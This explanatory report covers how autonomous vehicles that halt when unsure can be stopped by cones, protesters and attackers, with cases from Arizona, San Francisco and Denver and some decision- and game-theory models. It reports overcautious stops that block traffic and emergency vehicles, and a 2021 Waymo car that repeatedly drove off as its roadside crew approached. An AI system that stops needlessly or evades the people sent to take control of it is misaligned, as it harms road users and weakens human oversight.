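# Cheap physical obstruction of autonomous machines that stop when unsure

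## Why machines are built to stop when unsure

A stopping default is a design rule that makes a machine halt when it cannot establish that continuing is safe. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver on board, have one, as do many mobile robots and factory machines. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that autonomous vehicles generally stop when their software cannot determine what to do, then request help from a remote human. The rule prevents crashes, but it also means that anything that creates uncertainty, whether a plastic bag or a person deliberately obstructing the machine, can take it out of service.

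In 2021 a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, tried to turn right onto a four-lane road near Phoenix, Arizona. Traffic cones closed off the right lane, and the car stopped. BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that after a few minutes the car moved into the open left lane, then shifted position and blocked the whole road. Construction workers removed the cones, but the car stayed put for a few more minutes. It drove off when the roadside crew arrived, stopped at cones again, and drove off again as the crew approached. The crew finally disabled it, and a human took the wheel.

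The cones were harmless, and a human driver would probably have turned into the lane beside them, but the car's first halt still seems reasonable. Vice wrote of the same ride that the car never put its passenger in particular danger, and that a bolder car might have done something at the cones that hurt someone. Stopping loses time but avoids a guess that could kill someone if wrong. Yet causing a stop takes almost no money or effort. Security researchers use the term denial of service for making a system unavailable to its users without necessarily damaging or controlling it. A few cones did that to one car by accident, and a person could do it on purpose. A robotaxi's availability, the share of time in which it can do its job, therefore depends partly on how often people and events put something puzzling in its way.

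### Where the doubt comes from

Driving software runs in stages. A perception stage uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to list the objects around the car, while a localization stage works out where the car is. Planning comes next. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a study of overly cautious driving software, divides planning into three layers. Route planning picks the streets. Behavioural planning, the layer usually called the "planner", decides whether to go, stop, turn or change lane. Local planning turns that decision into an exact path, and a control module then steers and brakes the car along it.

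The machine can become unsure at any of these points. Sensors measure an object's outline far better than they measure what the object would do to the car. The engineering association SAE International publishes the standard vocabulary of automated driving, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It gives the example of a car that stops for something in its lane that looks too large to drive over but turns out to be an empty bag. Sometimes the software identifies every object correctly and the meaning of the scene is still unclear. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the car may ask a human which lane the cones are meant to close. A damaged sensor makes the machine unsure about everything in that sensor's field of view.

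The Arizona ride probably belongs with the unclear scenes. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but they add that no official report gives the cause. Waymo blamed incorrect guidance from its remote staff in a statement that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* (2021) prints in full. That explains why the car could not resume its route, but not why it needed guidance in the first place.

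Few planners of the kind Wan and colleagues examined use an explicit estimate of danger. In 2022, the planners in industry-grade systems were generally hand-written rules, which engineers made cautious by adding margins. One such margin is the safety buffer, the clearance a planner must keep from an object or person. An engineer who widens the buffer has decided, without writing down a probability, that the car should stop on weaker evidence.

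### What happens after the stop

Often the car waits, still processing sensor data, until the scene changes and becomes clear, and then drives on. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

When waiting is not enough, the car can request remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the vehicle while it still does its own driving. J3016 separates this from remote driving, in which the distant human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In the bag example, the assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant can also propose a new path, which Waymo's software may reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously,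 and this ratio works only as long as the cars request help at different times.

For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, part of a US Senate inquiry in early 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars request help from remote assistants. All seven declined to answer, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars stop because they are unsure, or how often those stops are unnecessary. Remote advice resolves some of a car's doubt but can also introduce errors. The companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his staff cited a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

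Remote staff also have little power to move a stopped car. Waymo told Senator Markey that some US employees could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a travel lane at 2 mph, but that they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

The last resort is to send a person to the car. Waymo tells riders that its roadside crew will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. During the Arizona ride, a support worker told the passenger that crews waited in a central spot, usually two to five miles away, and covered several cars at once rather than following individual ones. Under that arrangement, a stop that needs a visit lasts at least as long as the crew's drive, which may be slowed by traffic that the stopped car is holding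 up.

### What counts as a safe stop

When a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip, engineers want it to reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Robotaxis run at what the standard calls Level 4, which means that the car drives itself within set limits of place and conditions. If the system fails or the car leaves those limits, it must reach the minimal risk condition without human help. A car that pauses for advice about a bag looks the same to the driver behind, but its position under the standard is different because its trip is supposed to continue.

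The definition allows the car to stop in several places. It may leave the traffic lanes or return to a depot, but J3016 also accepts a stop "within its current travel path". BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, makes the stopping place depend on the setting. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might halt at once. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), from the international standards body ISO, sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in the lane.

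A legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022) objects that this comes close to a tautology, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the software can manage, the software always achieves it. The commentary proposes replacing the term with two others. The attainable condition is the best the automated system can do in its present state. The expected condition is what a working system should achieve given the road and the rest of the vehicle, which normally means a stop outside the active lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors a car needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best attainable outcome. The driving system has still failed, because the road and the wheels would have allowed a better one. The commentary concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard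 to draw. For example, it is unclear which side a brake actuator belongs to. Even so, separating the two conditions keeps a designer from counting every standstill as a success.

J3016's definition also mentions only the risk of a crash. People whom the stationary car delays do not come into it.

### Two kinds of error and a rule for choosing between them

A machine can stop when continuing would have been safe (an unneeded stop) or fail to stop when continuing is dangerous (a missed stop). Waymo's cars made both errors with water in Texas within a few weeks. *Waymo robotaxi in puddle gaffe just months before its London launch* (The Independent, 2026) describes a car in Austin holding up traffic at a puddle that other vehicles passed through easily. The puddle was the apparent cause, though FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road*, relied on a viewer's video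 and had asked Waymo for clarification. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio had slowed for a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, then driven in. *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. Cones have led to both errors too. They halted the Arizona car in 2021, and in November 2026 three Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

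A more timid setting reduces missed stops and adds unneeded ones, and a bolder setting does the reverse. Elementary decision theory gives a way to choose the setting. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm of continuing if it is, and *D* the cost of an unneeded stop. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, because the stop is a waste only if there was no danger. The machine should stop when continuing is the more expensive choice:

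*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

As an invented example, suppose that failing to stop for a real danger does 1,000,000 units of harm and an unneeded stop does 100. The threshold is then 100 / 1,000,100, so the machine should stop whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a stop can block an ambulance, as happened after a mass shooting in Austin (Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026)), and that the true average harm from an unneeded stop is 10,000. The threshold rises to 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1 in 100.

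With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a stop is easy to trigger. An object only has to keep the software from ruling out a danger, and ordinary rubbish can do that.

The two thresholds differ because the lower one leaves out part of *D*. A designer who counts only the passenger's delay and the crew's wages will build a machine that halts when the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, although on the fuller accounting it should keep going. One reason to expect this mistake is that the company pays for the crew, while other people bear the delay in the blocked lane. The company does bear the harm of a crash. Wan and colleagues note that one fatal accident can bring lawsuits and the suspension or sale of the business, whether or not the software was mainly at fault. They infer that commercial planners will lean towards caution. Outsiders cannot read the code to check this hypothesis, but the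 stops on public roads are consistent with it.

The formula assumes that stopping removes the danger, which is false on a fast road with traffic close behind. It also treats a needed stop as harmless. If a needed stop blocks the road just as an unneeded one does, the threshold becomes *D* / *H*, which is almost the same at these figures. More importantly, the formula treats *D* as fixed, when in practice it grows with every minute the car stands still and depends on where the car is standing. Braking for two seconds to take another look does very little harm, so a car can have a very low threshold for braking and a much higher one for staying put. Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both at once takes better information, from better sensors or from the human who can see that the bag is empty.

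### Accidents, protests, pranks and attacks

A machine's sensor data can be identical whatever the reason a cone is in front of it, and so can its decision to halt. The cone may have fallen off a truck. Activists may have put it there to make a political point, as opponents of robotaxis have done in San Francisco, or teenagers may have done it for a laugh. Someone may also have meant to hurt the company, the passenger or the city's traffic, and that intent separates an attack from a prank. Wan and colleagues suggest commercial rivalry, politics and money as possible motives.

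Roads and weather determine how often accidental obstructions occur, but a person who means to stop a car can do it repeatedly and choose the occasion. This is why Wan and colleagues treat a software flaw as more severe when someone triggers it deliberately than when it occurs by accident. A fleet's record in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once people try to stop it. The software also cannot safely learn to discount suspicious objects. If most odd objects in the road were pranks, the true value of *p* would fall and the rule would favour driving on, but a car that acted on this would also drive on when the object was a real hazard.

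Some obstructions would stop any driver. In 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*, men stand in front of a car in San Francisco and demand the passenger's phone number. A human driver would not have run them over either, and no improvement to the planner would make it right to drive on. Wan and colleagues exclude such direct blocking from their definition of a planning flaw because a car ought to stop for an obstacle placed squarely in its path. They define a flaw as a stop, or an abandoned turn or lane change, that normal driving practice does not call for. A rough test is whether a competent human in the same spot would have gone on. If so, the obstruction exploits excess caution, which engineers can address in the software. Otherwise, the remedy has to come from police, the law or the company's staff.

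The test is less clear-cut than it sounds, because a human driver who has to stop can still reverse, lean out of the window and argue, or look increasingly impatient. Someone who blocks a robotaxi faces none of that and can be fairly sure the car will wait. Several companies have complained that human drivers "bullied" their cars, and Wan and colleagues cite a Waymo car that had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of its cautious driving. A human at the same stop sign might have met the same behavior but would eventually have edged out.

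## Traffic cones and robotaxis in San Francisco and Denver

In 2023, activists in San Francisco began using traffic cones to stop robotaxis in protest against the spread of the vehicles. In autumn 2026, a man in Denver used cones to stop Waymo cars while he threw eggs at them. Neither the activists nor the Denver man needed technical skill or special equipment. An artist had published much the same idea in 2017, five years before robotaxis in San Francisco took paying customers.

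### A circle of salt

In *Autonomous Trap 001*, by the British artist James Bridle, a car sits in a parking lot near Mount Parnassus in Greece, inside a circle of salt that imitates a no-entry road marking. According to Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001*, a car programmed to obey the rules of the road cannot leave the circle without breaking its programming. Salt circles are also a traditional protection in magic, and Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* raises the question of whether the piece was a prank, a pagan ritual or a real discovery about transport. According to Jeu de Paume's *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017), the Paris arts centre included the piece in an online exhibition that ran from May to October 2017.

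Accounts differ on whether the car could drive itself. Inverse called the work a concept piece and wrote that the car in Bridle's video only seems autonomous. *Cover's comment*, a note in the journal *Tecnoscienza*, describes a research vehicle that Bridle built with cameras, neural networks and the artist's own software. Science Gallery London gives a similar description. Both versions could be true if Bridle built a self-driving system but drove the car by hand for the video. Neither describes a test in which software drove the car up to the salt and stopped, so the piece is better treated as a thought experiment than as evidence about real cars.

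The failure Bridle imagined also differs slightly from a default of stopping when unsure. The trapped car would stay put because it followed a traffic rule where the rule served no purpose, not because it was uncertain what the marking meant. A human driver would have driven over the salt.

### The 2023 protest

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against cars and for public transport. Its website dates from early 2022, according to SFist's *Renegade Group Disabling Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones Speaks Out* (2023). In Disconnect's interview *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones*, one activist recalled that a couple of members saw a robotaxi disabled by a cone at Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride. They had been looking for a form of direct action against the cars, and cones were easy to find and looked striking on camera.

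The group was targeting a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services across the state. On 13 July 2023, the commission was due to decide whether Waymo and its rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could expand to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. In early July, the group released a video urging others to join in and announced a "Week of Cone" leading up to the vote. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that activists also urged residents to take part in the commission's meeting. Videos of the stunt drew millions of views.

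The commission postponed the vote to 10 August, and a Safe Street Rebel activist told Disconnect that the delay was a sign the group's campaign was working. That may be true, but the activist offered no evidence. The commissioners later approved the expansion by three to one. Smart Cities Dive notes that first responders had objected.

By late August the group had stopped cars dozens of times in a few months, according to *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR report carried by KQED. The fleets were small by later standards. Waymo had a permit for 250 cars and ran about 100 at a time. Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 at night until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made it halve those numbers after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

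Cruise told Fortune that the protesters had little impact on its fleet. This is believable because a few dozen stops over several months cannot have reduced the availability of two fleets of that size by much. In any case, the organisers wanted publicity. One of them told NPR that the group liked the "funny image" of an ordinary cone disabling a car developed with billions of dollars of investment, and their spokesman told the local TV station KPIX that they wanted regulators to listen.

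The group also had two rules meant to limit who was harmed, but they did not help drivers behind a stopped car. Kerr (2023), in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, the broadcast version of the NPR report, said that members would not stop cars on bus routes or cars with passengers. Kerr watched them run up to one robotaxi, find people inside and wish them a good night. They then stopped an empty Waymo, which stayed in the middle of the street with its lights flashing.

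### Consent, congestion and crashes

Safe Street Rebel complained that the cars were already obstructing the city and that residents had never agreed to them. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser told NPR. The group had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders, including one in which a Waymo car ran over and killed a dog. Police and fire officials told NPR that driverless cars had interfered with rescue work 55 times in six months. Taylor, citing other newspapers, reported that the fire department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022 and that another 12 had affected the city's public transport between September 2022 and March 2023. The activist Disconnect interviewed also cited 66 incidents but said they all happened in the first half of 2023, which would make the problem look more frequent.

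The activist pointed out that voters do not elect the state commissioners, who could decide what happened on a city's streets over the objections of the city's own transport agency. Another member told Kerr that residents had become "unwilling beta testers". Manissa Maharawal, an assistant professor at American University who has studied protests against the technology industry in San Francisco, told NPR that companies often try out products there with very little input from the people who live there. The activist also claimed, without citing a survey, that most residents disliked the cars. There was some demand for them, since Taylor cites a Bloomberg report that more than 80,000 people were on the waiting list for Waymo rides in the city.

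Waymo called the cones vandalism and said it would report unwanted interference to the police, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. Cruise told Fortune that its cars gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered over two million meals to people short of food. It added that obstructing the cars could cause congestion for residents. On the day the vote was originally scheduled, Cruise argued in a full-page newspaper advertisement that human drivers are not good enough.

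Both companies also told NPR in 2023 that their cars had driven millions of miles without a human on board and without causing a death or a life-threatening injury. The Denver newspaper Westword later reported that a peer-reviewed study by Waymo found a significantly lower crash rate than that of human drivers. Westword also counted over 1,600 collisions involving Waymo cars that led to police reports since 2020. Three of them involved deaths, and the Waymo car was not considered at fault in any of the three.

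This does not address the protesters' complaint, since a fleet can have few crashes and still block a lot of streets. Cruise's point about congestion was fair, because the activists were adding slightly to the problem they complained about. A better planner would not have satisfied them. The group held that "all cars are bad", whoever or whatever is driving, and its members wanted the money and road space to go to trains, buses and bicycles.

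### Why the cars stayed where they were

The usual explanation in press reports, that the cone blinded or confused the car's sensors, is conjecture. Neither Cruise nor Waymo answered NPR's questions about it, and Kerr, who repeated the sensor explanation early in the broadcast, later told listeners that the cause was unclear. Waymo told The Drive that the protesters' understanding of how its cars work was "incorrect", but did not explain how they do work. Whatever Waymo meant, the cones did stop cars. KPIX spent a night with the activists and, according to SFist, filmed cars that halted, flashed their emergency lights and remained stuck until a technician arrived.

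Several other explanations fit that footage equally well, though they are also guesses. The software may have classified the cone as an obstacle in the car's path. It may have detected someone interfering with the car and stopped as a precaution, or the company may have required an inspection before the car could move again. Ziwen Wan, co-author of the planner study cited earlier, also pointed to overcautious programming when he spoke to NPR, but his findings were not specific to Cruise or Waymo.

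Whether the car made a mistake depends on why it stopped. If the cone blocked its view, stopping was correct, as it would be for a driver with a covered windscreen. If the view was clear and the software misclassified the cone as a hazard ahead, the stop was unnecessary and better software could prevent it. In both cases a human driver would have got out, moved the cone and driven on within a minute. Much of the harm therefore came from the wait for a technician, which a change to the planner would not necessarily shorten.

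### Eggs and cones in Denver

Waymo began a limited driverless service in Denver in September 2026. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, a man began targeting its vehicles there the same month. He would block one with his own car and traffic cones, throw eggs at it and drive away. The fullest account of the police report is in a news article quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Waymo counted at least 30 such episodes, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police, who believed that the same man was responsible. The figure of 30 is Waymo's, though some later articles attribute it to the police.

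Nobody has identified the man or heard his reasons. His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a ride service that competes with Waymo. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggested that the man might resent the competition, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

Waymo temporarily took the dirty cars out of service and spent about $2,000 on cleaning, but reported no permanent damage. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman for the Denver district attorney told the *Denver Post*, as quoted by Tangermann. The office regarded the case as a civil matter. It told *Denverite*, another local outlet, that it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. When Stumpf wrote on 3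 December, officials were still looking into whether the man's actions were a crime.

Waymo disputes that there was no damage, because it lost the use of the cars and had to pay to clean them. The cleaning bill is easier to prove than the lost use. Without the eggs, the man would still have kept the same cars out of use for as long as he stayed, but Waymo would have had no cleaning bill to show a prosecutor. Vandalism laws generally protect property, so they are a poor fit for someone who only delays the cars, though a law against obstruction could cover that.

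San Francisco prosecutors had charged a man over Waymo cars the year before, but the allegations were much more serious. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he faced four counts of vandalism over four incidents in July and August 2025. One involved a traffic cone. In the others he allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor, and caved in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside. The case is weak evidence that San Francisco would prosecute someone over a cone alone. In 2023 nobody seemed sure whether the protest was illegal, which is why the members of Safe Street Rebel wore masks and would not give their names.

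### What the stops cost, and who paid

In both cities, the people obstructing the robotaxis spent almost no money. The activists picked up cones already lying around San Francisco and travelled by electric bicycle. The Denver man needed eggs, a few cones and a car he was driving anyway. The obstruction mainly took time and carried some risk of arrest, which proved small. More than two months after the first Denver episodes, the police still did not know who the man was, although they had photographs and video of him.

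The cost to the operator is less clear. The $2,000 in Denver works out to about $67 per cleaning if it covers all 30 episodes, or nearly $290 if it covers only the seven that Waymo reported. Either sum is small for a company that has spent billions of dollars on its cars. Neither includes lost fares or staff time, the costs that a stop would cause even without eggs. Neither Cruise nor Waymo gave a cost for the San Francisco stops.

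Technicians cleared the cars that KPIX filmed in San Francisco, so each cone could mean the company had to send a technician across the city. Waymo must have collected or recalled the Denver cars at some point to clean them, but Stumpf and Tangermann do not explain how each one got moving again. It may have driven off by itself once the man had gone, or waited for a crew.

The largest gap in these accounts is how much the obstruction delayed other people. The San Francisco activists deliberately spared passengers and buses, but still left at least one car standing in a live street. Whether the Denver man took similar care is unknown, and neither Stumpf nor Tangermann mentions a delayed rider or driver. These cases therefore show the cleaning bill but almost nothing else about *D*, the cost of an unneeded stop in the stopping rule set out earlier. An operator would need the rest of *D* to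 decide how cautious its cars should be, and a city would need it to decide how much obstruction to tolerate.

### Whether the cars changed between 2023 and 2026

Cones still featured in stops of Waymo cars in 2026, but the Denver episodes cannot show that the company had fixed nothing in three years. The man used the cones differently from the San Francisco activists, and he also put his own car in the way. A human driver would have had trouble getting past his car too, so the Waymo cars might not have moved even without the cones. The police wrote that he set out the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", which describes his aim but not whether the cones or his car stopped it.

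Press accounts have mixed up two explanations for why cones stop the cars. Tangermann writes at one point that Waymo's cars treat cones as the edge of a no-go zone, and at another that the Denver man stopped them by obstructing their cameras. The camera explanation comes from the San Francisco protest, where it was already a guess, and it does not match the police report. The no-go explanation cannot hold for every cone, because in the same month as the Denver reports Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

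The San Francisco charges of 2025 fall between the two cases in time but do not show whether the cars had improved. The district attorney's summary mentions the cone but not how the car responded or how long it stood there. Cruise and Waymo never described the original weakness, and Waymo has not announced a fix. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since a public explanation could help imitators. Settling the question would require testing the same obstruction on the 2023 and 2026 software, which only Waymo is in a position to do.

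## People who stand in front of a robotaxi with riders inside

The activists who put cones on San Francisco's robotaxis in 2023 left a car alone if they found anyone in it. Since then, other people have stopped cars with riders inside, sometimes because of the riders. Besides blocking a lane, a stopped car keeps its passengers within reach of whoever is outside, which the activists had tried to avoid.

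### Three rides in San Francisco

The phone-number case that 404 Media covered happened in September 2024, when Amina Green was riding in a Waymo to a hair appointment. According to KQED, one man blocked the car, left, and returned with a second man. They held it there for a few minutes while its screen displayed a message that help was coming. After they left, the car didn't move until Green pressed the support button. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form of harassment* (2024) adds that support staff, who had seen the men through the car's cameras, asked Green whether she needed the police. She said no.

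The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a far more violent attack in January 2026 on three people riding home from a night out. A man crossed in front of their car, turned back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. One passenger, Doug Fulop, said it did not seem safe to run because the man was also trying to open the locked doors. The riders called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone but said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the riders would be fine with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders cheering the man on distracted him and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police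 arrived shortly afterwards.

On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson late at night. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that the car stayed still after one of the men grabbed it. While the men smashed its windows and climbed on it, remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) summarises Watson's July interview with the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Watson sat in the front passenger seat for about ten minutes as the windscreen shattered, unable to sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Neither summary records how the attack ended.

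In the cases where the ending is on record, the obstruction ended when the people outside the car chose to leave. The Star reports that five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025, banged on the windows for about five minutes, then gave up and rode away. ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* reports a 2024 San Francisco case in which a person tried to cover the car's sensors, then walked off after some minutes. None of these accounts describes Waymo's staff moving a car while the attacker was still beside it.

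### Why the car stays, and what riders wanted

Waymo has told riders its rule but explained little of its reasoning. After the 2024 sensor incident, it emailed the couple that it advises riders to stay inside when a pedestrian attacks the vehicle. On its help page, Waymo asks passengers not to touch the steering wheel or pedals, and the software would not let them take over anyway. They can use the app to make the car pull over or to change its destination. Support staff can do the same but cannot choose the car's route, a Waymo spokesman told The Washington Post. Philip Koopman, the safety expert quoted earlier, told the newspaper that riders also cannot make a car break the rules of the road, for instance by driving at a person in self-defence.

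The unstated reasons for keeping the car stopped are easy to infer. A person pressed up against a car is the kind of hazard that a stopping default exists for. In the stopping rule set out earlier, *p*, the chance that the danger is real, is close to 1. An agent watching through cameras would have to decide whether to move the car, and might have only seconds to tell an attacker from a drunk or from a bystander trying to help. If the company moved its cars towards people whenever a frightened rider asked, it would sooner or later hurt someone who posed no threat.

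When an attacker is outside, though, even a necessary stop can endanger the riders, and that danger has to be weighed against the reasons for staying still. If the man outside means what he shouts and can get in, staying may do as much harm as driving into him. Waymo's assurance about the locked doors therefore rests on the assumption that he cannot get in. The worst physical injury in these reports is Watson's possible cut, so that assumption has mostly held. Fulop, however, thought the man could eventually have broken through a window.

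"This can't be the policy to be trapped there," Fulop told the New York Times, which wrote that a taxi driver would simply have driven away. Another rider, whose car was stopped at a red light while a man outside flashed what looked like a knife, wished someone could have "slammed on the gas". The complaint is fairer in some cases than in others. The men in front of Green's car would have held up a human driver too. Fulop's attacker moved around, so a driver would probably have found a moment to leave. One of Watson's attackers was holding on to the car, and driving off could have killed him, but a driver could at least have sounded the horn, which would have endangered nobody and might have brought help.

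Some riders still did not want a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in Los Angeles, said that a driver could have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet. Green still felt safer in a Waymo than with ride-hailing drivers who had made her uncomfortable. Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed. Another woman had chosen robotaxis to avoid being alone with a strange man. After several young men followed her in their car, she thought she might be safer riding with someone else after dark.

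Riders also depend on the company for video of an incident. Waymo refused to give Watson the car's video of the attack. The police classified the case as "malicious mischief", and Barmann reports that they could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. The woman whom the young men followed had also asked for video, hoping it showed their number plate, and Waymo refused.

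### Crossing the road as a game of chicken

Years before these attacks, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that cars which always yield would invite people to step in front of them. He used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, to model a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At the crossing, the driver can yield or keep going. The pedestrian can step out and risk injury or, as Scientific American describes the alternatives, wait for an unknown time or take a different route.

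Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a blog post on the same work, argues that a self-driving car removes this doubt. Pedestrians know that the car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law, so they can cross "with impunity" as long as it can detect them in time to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, when he replaced the human driver in his model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian went from losing the game to winning it.

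A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing at once and loses 10,000 if the car hits them. Let *q* be the chance that the car fails to yield. Stepping out is then worth

1 − 10,000 × *q*,

which is above zero whenever *q* is below 1 in 10,000. If the pedestrian thinks that one driver in 1,000 will fail to stop, stepping out is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and it is better to wait. If *q* is zero, stepping out is worth 1 every time. A car that everyone knows will always yield therefore never gets priority over anyone who wants to cross, and on a busy street it may hardly move.

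Millard-Ball pictured the result in 2050, with traffic in dense city centres at a standstill and children playing basketball on residential streets. He saw some good in this. Planners could protect traffic speeds with fences along the pavement and fines for jaywalking, or accept the change and give pedestrians more street space.

### The same game in small steps

In Millard-Ball's game each side decides once, but real encounters unfold over several seconds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models them as a chain of small games called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time, and a collision is far worse. Neither can steer around the other, and each can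 signal only by changing speed.

The solution works backwards from the end. Let *y* and *x* be the number of squares that the car and the pedestrian still have to cover. The value of that position, *v*(*y*, *x*), is what each player can expect from a small game with four possible outcomes:

- both go slow, leading to *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1)
- the car goes slow and the pedestrian fast, leading to *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2)
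- the car goes fast and the pedestrian slow, leading to *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1)
- both go fast, leading to *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2)

Each small game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The values of the final positions are known because the players have either collided or got through. A computer works backward from these to calculate the values of earlier positions.

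If one player is clearly closer to the crossing point, that player goes first. If they are level, each slows down with a probability that rises toward one half as they get nearer. That is about the best they can do, because each has to do the opposite of the other and they have no way to agree on who does what. As soon as only one of them slows, the other goes through. The model doesn't include stopping completely, so two players who both slow down at the last moment still collide.

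*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) concludes from this that a car can make progress only if it poses a credible threat. It must keep a small chance of not yielding, and with it an even smaller chance of hitting someone. In the invented example, a car that failed to yield slightly more than once in 10,000 times would persuade a pedestrian who weighed the risks to wait. But children and drunk people do not weigh the risks, and some people would never have heard of the policy. If a million people stepped out anyway, cars following this policy would hit about 100 of them.

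The Sequential Chicken model has no option to stop completely, which also limits what it can explain about the attacks in San Francisco. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explain that leaving this option out guarantees that every game ends. A robotaxi can stop completely and wait for as long as someone stays in front of it. The model describes two parties who both want to get past, so it explains little about a standoff.

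### Discomfort instead of danger

Camara and Fox say that programming a car to hit someone occasionally is undesirable and unethical. They propose replacing this rare, severe penalty with a mild, frequent one, because the same equations apply to both. If the penalty is 3 instead of 10,000, a pedestrian who gains 1 by crossing will wait if the car imposes the penalty in more than one out of three encounters.

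They mention horns, jets of water and video screens that draw attention to an antisocial pedestrian. They chose to study an option from proxemics, the field concerned with how much space people like to keep around themselves. The car would come close enough to make an over-assertive pedestrian uncomfortable, without touching them.

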